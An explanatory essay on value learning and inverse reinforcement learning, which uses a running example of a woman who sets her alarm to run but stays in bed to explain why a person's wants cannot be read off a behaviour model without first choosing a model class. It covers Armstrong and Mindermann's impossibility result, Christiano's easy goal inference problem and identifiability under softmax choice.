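# Locating a person's wants in a model of their behaviour, and why the kind of model has to be chosen first

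## What does it mean to find a person's wants inside a model of their behaviour?

A model of a person's behaviour predicts what they will do in a given situation. Navigation apps use simple models to forecast which road a driver will take, and online shops use others to forecast a customer's next purchase. Finding a person's wants in such a model is a separate task. It means identifying part of the model, or calculating something from it, and having good grounds for calling the result what the person is trying to bring about, or what they would choose on their own terms. Economists, who usually call wants preferences, have long tried to infer them from people's choices. Computer scientists took up the task around 2000, and some hope to build AI systems that act on what people want without anyone having to write it all down first.

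A model can predict everything a person does without containing any part that represents what the person wants. To find wants in a model, we first have to choose what form a model of a person should take. One common choice is a set of goals and a procedure that turns them into actions. Behaviour alone does not determine which form to choose, and different forms can give different wants for the same person.

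### Ana's alarm

Ana sets her alarm for six every evening so that she can run in the morning. On eight mornings out of ten she switches it off and goes back to sleep. Suppose a program has tracked her behaviour for years and now predicts both acts without fail. One of her friends is sure she wants to run and gives in at six. Another thinks she wants her sleep, and enjoys going to bed as someone who will run tomorrow. Both friends can accept every forecast the program makes and still disagree about what she wants.

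Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave exact terms for this sort of disagreement. A *policy*, π, is the full rule for what a person does in each situation. Roughly, Ana's is to set the alarm in the evening and, at six, to switch it off eight times in ten and otherwise get up. A *reward function*, R, represents the person's wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and limits. A planner and a reward function form a *decomposition* of the observed policy if together they produce it, so that p(R) = π.

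Ana's mornings can be split into a planner and a reward function in at least two ways. In the first, the planner picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, a rule known as softmax choice or Boltzmann rationality. If sleeping scores 1.39 more than running, this planner stays in bed on four mornings out of five, since e to the power 1.39 is about 4. The second planner works the same way, except that it first adds 3 points to whatever is most comfortable at that moment. If running scores 1.61 more than sleeping, the added points put sleeping 1.39 ahead, and this planner also stays in bed on four mornings out of five. Ana wants to sleep under the first decomposition and usually does, whereas under the second she wants to run but the comfort of bed usually keeps her there. Both planners can also account for her evenings, because a large enough reward for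 setting the alarm makes it practically certain that she sets it.

The record of what Ana does at ten in the evening and at six in the morning doesn't show which of her acts express her wants and which are lapses. Someone who says the alarm shows that she wants to run, because nobody sets an alarm for a run they don't want, may well be right about her, but they are adding that judgement to the record.

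A *model class* is the set of models an observer is willing to consider, along with a decision about which part of each model counts as the wants. Suppose the class contains only the first planner, combined with every possible reward function. Then Ana's mornings fix the gap between sleeping and running at 1.39. Her wants on this point are *identifiable*, meaning that within this class the data leave a single answer, apart from differences that do not matter, such as adding the same constant to every reward. Now let the class include comfort bonuses of any size. If the bonus is 3, she prefers running by 1.61; if it is 1, she prefers sleeping by 0.39; and every other size gives a different answer. Observing Ana for another ten years would not narrow these down. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats ambiguity of this general kind as a fact about the model rather than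 a fault in any method of estimation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that two methods may generate the same policy while giving "reward" different meanings.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and a machine searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Assuming that behaviour is optimal fixes the planner before any data come in. Applied to Ana, this assumption implies that she wanted to sleep on the eight mornings and to run on the other two, and that something must have differed between them. *Dynamic Discrete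 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares IRL with economists' models of choice, describes two uses that Ng and Russell had in mind. Inferred rewards might help to explain how people and animals learn, and a machine might use them to act successfully in a particular domain.

*Value learning* is the wider project of having an AI system infer what people want and act on it. *What is ambitious value learning?*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, describes its most demanding form, in which the system learns from human behaviour an explicit function that captures what people care about, and then maximises that function. The hope is that the system will make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Shah points out that much work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has the smaller aim of imitation.

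### A labelled place for the wants, or none

In 2019, as part of a series of posts on value learning, Charlie Steiner described two ways to get a model of a person. In one, the designer writes the model by hand, with one part for the person's beliefs and another for their values, and software then tunes the model's numbers until it fits recorded behaviour. For Ana, the designer might include one slot for what she believes a run does for her, one for how much she wants to run, and one for the comfort bonus. After the tuning, anyone can read the number in the second slot. The wants are easy to find because the designer decided where they would be. Whether that number measures how much Ana wants to run depends on whether she works the way the designer assumed, and Steiner saw a tension between models with clear values and models with realistic psychology.

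The other way is to train a model only to predict. Engineers might give a large neural network Ana's bedtimes, the weather and her diary, and adjust its millions of internal numbers until it forecasts her mornings as accurately as it can. No one has labelled those numbers. If one of them, or a pattern across thousands of them, corresponds to wanting to run, someone still has to find it, and they need some idea of what to look for.

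In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) describes running into this problem while trying to work out how an AI system could model people on their own terms, instead of as ideal agents with defects added. The models he imagined got more and more detailed, until he had to admit that they were too fine-grained to have a basic object that was "the values".

Steiner gave a reason in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. He argued that human values appear only in a narrow band of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics, while a system scored only on prediction is pushed toward a lower level. With enough data, the best forecaster of Ana's mornings might track her sleep debt and hormones without representing her as wanting anything. A commenter asked why a system that understands the level below a person's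 values couldn't express the values in those terms, and noted that travellers learn what foreigners care about even though people's brains encode things differently. Steiner answered that the choice of level matters in new cases. Someone who wants to be "healthy" and someone who wants their organs kept in their present state would choose alike today, but might choose differently once medicine could turn them into cyborgs.

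The commenter is right that a low-level description can contain all the information needed to calculate a want. But the calculation also needs a rule for what counts as a want, and training for accuracy does not supply one. A good predictor will reproduce what people say about themselves, but that does not help much. The discussion under Steiner's post *Humans aren't agents* includes a sketch of a psychological model in which several parts together fill the role of "wants", sometimes reinforcing and sometimes opposing one another. Such a model could produce Ana's sentence "I really do want to run" at the right moment without any component that stands for wanting. Steiner concluded that an AI system would have to learn to describe people as people describe one another, by their beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

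### The easy goal inference problem

Hand-written models and bare predictors both have practical problems, such as too little data or computing power, and these can hide the conceptual one. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), removed the practical problems by assumption. In his "easy goal inference problem", the solver has unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a table that lists what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

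These assumptions are very generous. Ana's table has a row for the alarm ringing after a bad night, a row for the morning after a doctor's warning, and a row for the day a stranger offers her a hundred euros to get up. Shah, whose sequence of posts on value learning includes Christiano's, even allows data from simulated worlds in which the person has false memories of their whole life. The table also covers how Ana would act in settings where no one has seen her. Predicting this is a serious problem in practice, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much limited observation leaves open about an agent's choices once its environment shifts. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar assumption and conclude that an observer who already knows the whole policy can learn nothing more by watching. Christiano also asks for only a rough answer, in any sensible format.

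Christiano grants all this so that any remaining difficulty can't be blamed on slow machines or too little data, and he still thinks the problem "remains wide open". The table doesn't mark which rows show Ana getting what she wants and which show her failing to, and more rows of the same kind would not add that information. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a policy never determines its own decomposition. Christiano expects the problem to stay hard even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy universe. He allows that enough progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question is badly defined.

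An obvious way to find what Ana wants is to look up the row in which somebody asks her. A commenter on Shah's post proposed a careful version of this. We would first learn how people would like their lives to go while they work out their values, perhaps in safe surroundings with time to think and talk, and then infer their values only from lives of that sort. Shah replied that this proposal also contains an account of mistakes, because it assumes that everything people do could be mistaken except what they say about how they want their life to go. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind, and possibly good enough, but that it could still be false. The commenter agreed, and admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go. Ana may also give a different answer in the evening than she gives at six.

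### Why a perfect copy is not enough

Many purposes require only a prediction of what a person will do, not knowledge of what they want. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to bring good prediction of human behaviour and the ability to match experts, and he regards IRL as a powerful approach where matching an expert is the goal. He is concerned with what happens later, when people ask AI systems for better decisions than the available human experts can make. A perfectly accurate model of a person leads, in his phrase, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". A perfect copy of Ana, put in charge of her mornings, will switch off the alarm on eight out of ten of them. Improving the model's accuracy can't change that, because the model is already perfectly accurate.

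To serve Ana better than she serves herself, a system has to know where to depart from what she does. Under the first decomposition, her only mistakes are random slips away from the bed she prefers, so a system that corrects them lets her sleep on all ten mornings. Under the second, the comfort bonus is also a mistake, and a system that corrects for both it and the random slips gets her up on all ten. The same recorded behaviour therefore leads to opposite advice. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". It determines which parts of a person's policy the system should throw out. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) rests on a closely related premise, that anyone who knows both a person's policy and the ways in which they are irrational can deduce what they want.

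The error models in use when Christiano wrote were very simple. Some added random noise to the observations, and others assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions, as Ana's first planner does. Christiano objects that people's decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from rational choice with noise added. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be "reproductive success", which is no use to anyone who wants to help Ana. He doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing their behaviour completely. Machine learning in its usual form doesn't supply the error model either, because it selects whichever model predicts better, and Ana's two decompositions predict equally well.

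Some people think it would be enough for an AI system to mimic a human. In the exchange under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner wrote that he would count it as a failure if an AI system did exactly what a human would do. The commenter asked whether a faithful digital copy of a benevolent person would not bring about a good outcome, and added that if no human can be trusted that far, humans cannot be trusted to build such systems either. That is a fair reply to Steiner. It does not affect Christiano's claim that copying stops at the human level, because a benevolent copy might be well worth having and still stop there.

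Christiano also concedes that the inference works in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple error model is more or less correct; "so far this has been good enough", he writes. His example is driving from one point to another, and later results support him, at least in part. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes the judgement that IRL has had great success in predicting trajectories and in guiding self-driving vehicles through new scenes. Christiano does not expect the approach to extend to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where a decision has consequences well outside any simple domain.

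Even for driving, inferred rewards need careful interpretation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* cautions that when a model leaves out something that matters to travellers, the learned reward can absorb their beliefs or the constraints on them. A driver who avoids the bridge because she wrongly believes it is closed will look like one who dislikes bridges. This hardly matters for forecasting next Tuesday's traffic, but it matters a good deal for deciding whether to build another bridge. Narrowness in Christiano's sense also has little to do with the number of options. Ana has only two at six in the morning, but a simple error model still cannot be trusted with her, because her friends disagree about whether she is behaving more or less rationally at that moment.

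## Why does perfect prediction leave the wants open?

Christiano assumes the solver has Ana's complete policy and still sees no way to read her wants off it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave a mathematical reason in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published this paper on Occam's razor in 2018 under a different title. The paper proves in one line that every reward function fits every policy. Its harder result is that choosing the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually resolve this sort of problem, does not lead to the sensible explanation here.

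### Every reward function fits every policy

In their model, a person lives in a world with finitely many situations and actions, and each action leads to the next situation with fixed probabilities. The policy π assigns one action to each situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. The observer knows π perfectly and has to find the planner p and the reward function R that together produce it.

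These policies are deterministic, so we have to simplify Ana's behaviour. Suppose she sets her alarm every evening and switches it off every morning. Her world has two situations. In the evening she can set the alarm or leave it off, and when it rings at six she can switch it off and go back to sleep or get up and run.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem. Ana's record therefore can't exclude any reward function. The only planners it excludes are those that would never produce her behaviour from any reward function.

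Banning planners that ignore their input would not solve the problem, even though such a planner seems like a trick. Ana's behaviour can be split up in other ways, and some of them do use the reward function.

### Five decompositions of one routine

A *greedy* planner takes whichever action has the highest reward at that moment, without looking ahead. If its reward function assigns 1 to setting the alarm in the evening, 1 to switching it off at six, and 0 to the alternatives, it produces Ana's routine. On this account, she wants to do exactly what she does, and she never makes a mistake.

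An *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest reward. If we negate the greedy planner's reward function, Ana's two habitual acts score −1 and the alternatives still score 0, so the anti-greedy planner picks her habitual acts. Under this model, she wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time. The *indifferent* planner, from the proof of Theorem 1, produces her routine from any reward function. If that function is zero everywhere, she wants nothing.

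Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate because they don't match anyone's idea of what a person wants. In each pair, one part is little more than a copy of Ana's behaviour, and the other contributes almost nothing.

A sensible decomposition might give 1 point to running and 0 to everything else. In the evening, its planner predicts that Ana will follow through, and sets the alarm only if there is something to gain by it. At six, the planner adds 3 points to staying in bed, so Ana sleeps because staying in bed now scores 3 and running scores 1.

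The sensible decomposition also has a mirror image. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. If −p receives the reversed reward function −R, the two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. In the mirror image, Ana dreads running. Her planner steers her towards it every evening, and the comfort of her bed keeps her from it every morning.

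| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner | What Ana wants | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for setting the alarm and for switching it off, 0 for the alternatives | Takes the action with the highest reward at that moment | To do exactly what she does | Leave her routine alone |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for setting the alarm and for switching it off, 0 for the alternatives | Takes the action with the lowest reward at that moment | To do the opposite of what she does | Stop her setting the alarm, and get her up if it rings |
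| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces her routine from any reward function | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Sensible | 1 for running, 0 for everything else | Plans ahead in the evening, then adds 3 points to bed at six | To run | Get her out for a run |
| Mirror image | −1 for running, 0 for everything else | Reverses the sign, then works like the sensible planner | Not to run | Make sure she doesn't run |

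All five make the same forecast for every evening and every morning of her life. Armstrong lists pairs of the same five kinds in a post called *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, and adds a case in which more than one reading is reasonable. An agent starts out pressing the first of two buttons and changes to the other each time an outsider flips a switch. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch works like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from tiresome social obligations. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. All three readings fit the agent's behaviour, even though we know the whole rule it follows.

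### Why more mornings don't help

An observer who reasons with probabilities would start with some opinion about which reward functions are likely, and then ask how probable Ana's behaviour is under each. That second quantity is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, and where we assume that a person's planner doesn't depend on her reward function. Without chance in the model, P(π | R, p) is 1 if p turns R into π and 0 if it doesn't. So P(π | R) is just the total prior probability of the planners that turn R into Ana's routine. It has no value until somebody says how probable the planners are, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nothing in the behaviour supplies those probabilities.

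Suppose an observer considers only the sensible planner and its mirror image, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Ana's routine then has probability 0.9 if she wants to run and 0.1 if she dreads it, so an observer who began with no opinion about her wants should now give odds of nine to one that she wants to run. Another observer who watched the same routine, but started with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, would give odds of nine to one that she dreads it. Watching her for another thousand mornings won't change either observer's odds, because both accounts predict each morning with certainty.

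Computer scientists already knew of other ambiguities in inferred rewards, some of which remain even when the planner is known. Observing a person in many different environments can reduce some of these. In their NeurIPS abstract, Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish the ambiguity they describe as one that no number of environments will resolve. A new environment adds rows to Ana's policy, but each fits every reward function just as the old rows did.

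They also describe the result as an instance of a much older problem. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that facts about what *is* the case can't establish what *ought* to be without a premise that connects the two. Armstrong and Mindermann put behaviour in the place of "is" and the reward function in the place of "ought". The match is a bit loose, since "Ana wants to run" describes Ana and doesn't yet tell anyone to wake her. But the same logic applies, because the premises describe only what she does, and inferring what she wants from them requires an assumption about her planner.

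Scientists live comfortably with a similar kind of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another of Armstrong's posts, invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment will ever separate the two theories, so the odds between them never change. Hardly anyone needs to care, since an engineer could use either one to make the same predictions. (The discussion notes an exception: someone who cares about angels might act differently if they believed in them.)

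Two accounts of what a person wants can also predict the same behaviour, but here the choice between them matters as soon as a machine acts on one. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. A system might conclude that she would rather not, and drinks it only because she can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it act as if they do, and that everyone who abstains is making a mistake. Both conclusions can fit everything people do. Most of us would accept the one about coffee and be horrified by the one about heroin, for reasons that don't come from the predictions.

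### How large the loss can be

The usual measure here is *regret*, the amount of reward that someone misses compared with the best they could have done. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the reward functions that might turn out to be the true one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on it in a neighbouring problem. Their agent receives a reward signal that may be wrong in some situations, like a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the highest possible reading. If the true rewards could be anything, and the errors could be anything too, then every policy π satisfies

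Reg(π) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′),

where Reg is worst-case regret and the maximum runs over all policies π′. In other words, the best policy in existence can do no better than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each possible world with an opposite. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a situation worth r in one world is worth 1 − r in the other. The errors differ by exactly enough to offset this, so the agent sees the same signal in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds therefore add up to t. In the pair of worlds with the largest gap between the best and worst possible total rewards, the agent's two regrets add up to the largest regret possible, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.

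Armstrong and Mindermann prove the same bound for inferred wants, using R and −R as the opposites. They add that watching the person first does not help, because by Theorem 1 it rules out no reward function.

Suppose a system manages 100 of Ana's mornings, each worth 1 if she spends it as she wants and 0 if not. Getting her up on n of them loses 100 − n if she wants to run and n if she wants to sleep. The larger of these losses is always between 50 and 100. Getting her up every other day keeps it at 50, and the system can do that without having watched her. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a very similar example, in which the reward lies in one of two states and nobody knows which. No policy beats alternating between them, and alternating loses half of the attainable value.

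This bound covers the worst case, which includes reward functions that nobody would take seriously, so an ordinary inference program won't necessarily get half of what matters wrong. Everitt and colleagues say their result is no surprise, since allowing every conceivable error removes any connection between the signal and the truth. They take it as a reason to state exactly what the connection is. The same goes for planners, and an observer who allows only a few of them may do far better than the bound.

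### Preferring the simplest explanation

The paper's main new claim is that a preference for simple hypotheses probably won't select the sensible decomposition over its rivals in the table. Such a preference usually solves the problem raised by results like Theorem 1, which are known as No Free Lunch theorems. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and scientists draw the smooth one.

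The paper measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, whereas a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list. To apply this to Ana, we would look for the shortest program that produces both a planner and a reward function, and check that together they give her policy. (The real Ana, that is, with a lifetime of possible situations. In the toy version everything is short.)

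A program that outputs the planner and the reward function cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone, because running the planner on the reward function gives the policy.

The degenerate pairs sit just above that floor. Suppose we have the shortest program for Ana's policy. Building the pairs takes only a few basic operations, each of them a line or two of code:

- To get the indifferent planner, write a function that ignores its input and runs the policy. Zero reward takes almost no code.
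- To get the greedy planner's reward function, run the policy and return 1 if the action matches what Ana does and 0 if it doesn't. The greedy planner itself only has to pick the action with the highest number.
- To get the anti-greedy pair, add minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann state the result in two propositions, first informally and then formally. The degenerate pairs are generally among the simplest that fit the policy. The sensible pair and its mirror image are both more complex than the degenerate pairs and about as complex as each other, since they differ by minus signs.

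The floor explains why the degenerate pairs are simple, but it doesn't show that the sensible pair is complex. The paper's argument for that uses a function B, which measures how far a person falls short in each situation. B is the reward for what she does minus the highest reward available to her then. For the greedy and indifferent pairs B is 0 everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere, so a few characters of code can describe B in each case. For the sensible account of Ana, B is 0 in the evening and −1 at six. For the sensible account of a whole person, B would be an enormous, irregular list, with entries for every bias, every lapse of memory and every short-term sacrifice for a long-term plan. The sensible pair has to contain enough information to generate this list as well as the policy, so unless there is a short way to compute the list from the policy, the sensible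 pair must be longer than the degenerate ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that the policy takes a million bits to describe, the degenerate pairs take 100 more, and the sensible pair takes 10,000 more. Observers who favour simplicity commonly halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit. They would then favour a degenerate pair over the sensible one by a factor of 2 to the power 9,900, and no observation would change that ratio.

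Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes hardly longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner would normally have to run the policy once for every available action, but if a planner may read the source code of its reward function, it can detect that the code is only a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the zero reward, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a pair that treats half of Ana's situations in the indifferent way and the other half in the greedy way.

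Machine-learning engineers use *regularisation* rather than Kolmogorov complexity or these variants. Regularisation penalises a model for, say, having large internal numbers. In his introduction to Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah notes that its proof does not clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, but he reads the result as suggesting that such techniques would also fall short.

### Where the simplicity argument is weak

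Length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann grant that the sensible pair is extremely short in some specially made languages. If a language had a built-in command for "a human being with the usual human weaknesses", the sensible account of Ana would need only a line or two. This limits what they have shown, but it hardly helps an observer who hoped to do without assumptions, because whoever put that command into the language had already decided what counts as a weakness.

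The three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper disagreed about its worth. One complained that it made strong claims with few facts to support them and included no human doing a task. This reviewer added that the ambiguity of inferred rewards is well known and that existing methods perform well enough, with some guarantees. That objection is fair for copying skilled behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the inferred reward to improve on the behaviour, which is the purpose that makes the table alarming. Another reviewer praised the paper for giving a theoretical reason to study human irrationality more closely.

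The remaining reviewer, who was the most searching, wrote that the bound on regret was already in Everitt and colleagues, with the planner now in place of the corrupted signal. In the reviewer's view, the novelty therefore lay in the argument about simplicity, which rested on an assumption the paper had not justified. In the version under review, the formal theorem required that describing B along with the policy take more than 5C extra bits, where C is a constant large enough to cover the overhead of all the basic operations. Nobody had shown how large C was, and the larger it is, the stronger the assumption. The reviewer also thought the 5 had been picked to make the proof work. The reviewer found the reply's explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the bound.

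That assumption is still the weakest part of the argument. Suppose Ana's brain contains something like the sensible planner and the sensible reward function, and the shortest program for her policy works by running that planner on that reward function. The sensible pair would then be as short as any pair that produces her policy can be. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they would have to contain the sensible pair and would be slightly longer.

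Physics shows that this is a real possibility. A physical theory also has two parts, laws and initial conditions, which together produce the history of the universe. We could write the whole history into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, or leave the initial conditions empty and write the history into the laws. Both accounts are degenerate in the same sense as Ana's, and both lie just above the floor. Most physicists would still expect a search for the shortest account to find the real laws, because these compress the history so well that the shortest program for it probably uses them. Nobody has proved whether the shortest program for a person uses anything like her wants. If Christiano is right about the tangle of processes behind human decisions, there is little reason to expect it to, and the informal argument about B is a good reason for doubt, though not a proof.

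Even if the shortest program did derive Ana's behaviour from her wants, there would be another program of about the same length with the signs reversed. A program that stores a table of rewards and looks for the highest total behaves exactly like one that stores the table with its signs reversed and looks for the lowest, and neither is clearly shorter. If we found the second program in Ana's head, we would probably call its table a list of penalties and conclude that she wants to avoid them, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the program's length.

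A more practical objection to Theorem 1 is that it admits planners no one would consider. A commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich, when a stabbing had been equally possible. The commenter argued that this one example is enough to rule out the accounts on which people want the opposite of what they do, or want nothing, and that there are plenty of other natural assumptions to use.

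Armstrong agreed that any particular bad account is easy to rule out, but he worried about how many would remain. A vast number of reward functions are simpler than the sensible one, and each new assumption removes only some of them. He thought that by the time we had added enough assumptions, we would in effect have written the sensible reward function by hand. The commenter replied that each example removes many bad candidates at once. Armstrong still doubted that a few simple constraints would be enough, and expected them to look trickier the more explicitly they were written down. He added that he did not want to give up on inverse reinforcement learning and was looking for a way around his own result. The commenter then wrote some constraints down as a scoring rule: a planner and reward function should together predict what people do and avoid what they refrain from doing, the reward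 function should also favour those same choices directly, and both parts should be simple.

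## What can be recovered once the model class is fixed?

In practice, researchers who infer rewards choose one planner, often softmax choice, instead of searching through every possible one. They then look for rewards that would make that planner behave like the person they observed. Theorem 1 no longer prevents them from learning about the person's rewards, because most reward functions produce the wrong behaviour with that planner. The person's choices now reveal a good deal about their wants, and for the common planners mathematicians have worked out exactly what those choices leave undetermined.

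### Ana's mornings under softmax choice

Take the Ana who sleeps on eight mornings out of ten. Under softmax choice, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their *value*, Q, which counts an action's immediate reward and everything it leads to later. For her choice at six,

β × [Q(sleep) − Q(run)] = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how strongly she tends towards the better option. If β is 1, sleeping is worth 1.39 more to her than running, the figure we used earlier. If β is 10, she responds to much smaller differences, and a gap of 0.139 produces the same choices. If β is −1, the gap is −1.39, so she wants to run but tends to pick whatever she wants less.

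Her mornings therefore fix only the product of β and the gap. We can still compare her wants without knowing the size of β. Suppose that an offer of five euros gets Ana out running on half of her mornings. Then sleeping in is worth five euros to her, whether β is 1 or 10. Her response to the money doesn't determine the sign of β, because a β of −1 also fits if she dislikes money. An observer therefore has to assume that people tend towards what they want. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, and it builds in this assumption by defining softmax choice with a positive β.

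Watching Ana for longer helps once β is set to 1, whereas a thousand mornings didn't change the odds when the planner was unknown. After ten mornings, eight of them in bed, the usual 95 per cent range for the gap is about −0.2 to 2.9, so she might prefer running. After a thousand mornings with the same proportion in bed, the range is about 1.2 to 1.5.

### Two sets of rewards for one routine

At six, both of Ana's options lead to the same situation the next evening, so the difference in their values is the difference in their immediate rewards. Most choices, such as setting her alarm, also change what happens next, and they reveal only the total of what she gets now and what she expects later. We can move reward between the two without changing anything she does.

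*Potential shaping* is the general form of this. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The *discount factor*, γ, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. Entering a situation now adds γΦ to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ, which is worth γΦ at the time of entry. The two cancel, so the differences in value between the actions in a given situation stay the same.

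For Ana, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 0 in the evening and −10 when the alarm rings. Setting the alarm then loses 9 points, and each of her two options at six gains 10.

| Action | Ritual rewards | Morning rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Set the alarm in the evening | 8 | −1 |
| Leave it off | 0 | 0 |
| Go back to sleep at six | 1.39 | 11.39 |
| Run at six | 0 | 10 |

A softmax planner with a β of 1 gives the same behaviour with the ritual rewards as with the morning rewards. Ana sets the alarm on more than 99 evenings in 100 and sleeps in on eight mornings out of ten. With the ritual rewards, she enjoys setting the alarm for its own sake, much as her sceptical friend supposed, while with the morning rewards she finds setting it a slight nuisance and does it because she likes being awake at six, whether or not she then runs.

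Skalse and colleagues prove that when β and the workings of the world are known, softmax behaviour determines the reward function except for potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible results that leave its expected reward unchanged. Suppose Ana must decide whether to run before seeing the weather, and half of all mornings are wet. Her choices depend on the average of what a dry run and a wet run are worth to her. If that average is 0, a dry run could be worth 5 and a wet one −5, or the other way round, and her choices would be the same.

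Neither freedom matters for every purpose. Skalse and colleagues suggest comparing the ambiguity left by the data with how much the intended use can tolerate. If all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer to our question, we can use any of them. Sleep comes out best at six in both columns of the table, so a system that advises Ana about her present mornings doesn't need to choose between them.

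The choice between reward functions matters if Ana's world changes. If she gets a new clock that rings at six whatever she does, but still has the button that used to set it, pressing the button no longer affects what happens next, so only its immediate reward counts. She would keep pressing it almost every evening under the ritual rewards, but on about 27 evenings in 100 under the morning rewards. If she moved somewhere it never rains, a run would be worth either 5 or −5 to her, and her behaviour in the old climate doesn't show which.

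Skalse and colleagues prove that if a change of environment alters the probabilities of an action's results, then for any average reward one picks, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. They point out that this depends on letting rewards vary with an action's result. If rewards depend only on the situation and the action, the freedom that caused the problem in the weather example disappears, though potential shaping remains.

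Watching Ana use the new clock for a few weeks would also show which column is right. In her small world, the only remaining ambiguity would be a constant added to all four rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved more generally that if someone is a softmax planner who looks ahead, observing them in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines their rewards up to a constant. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that no number of environments would settle a person's wants, because Cao and colleagues assume the planner is already known. They also assume the person wants the same things in both environments, so this approach would fail if the new clock changed how Ana feels about mornings.

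Another remedy is to build the shaping term into the model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, describes a method by Justin Fu and colleagues that trains one network for the reward and another for the potential. Fu's team tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant", learning the reward first and then disabling two of the ant's legs. An ant trained with the learned reward developed a new, crawling gait, while one trained by a method that only imitates behaviour failed completely. The proof that the reward network learns the true reward (plus a constant) assumes a world without chance, and rewards that depend only on the situation, not on what the person does in it. Ana's rewards don't meet the second condition, because they depend on whether she sleeps or runs in the same situation.

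### People who never slip

Assuming that a person always behaves optimally, as Ng and Russell did, leaves much more open about what they want than assuming softmax choice does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names degeneracy as a key issue throughout, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always among them, since every action is then as good as any other.

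We can rule out the zero reward by assuming that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Under this assumption, if Ana never runs, running can't be as good as sleeping. Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards remain possible. We can still assign any value to each situation. The rewards for Ana's habitual acts have to add up to those values, but each alternative can have any reward that leaves it worse than the habit, so sleeping could be better than running by a hundredth of a point or by ten thousand.

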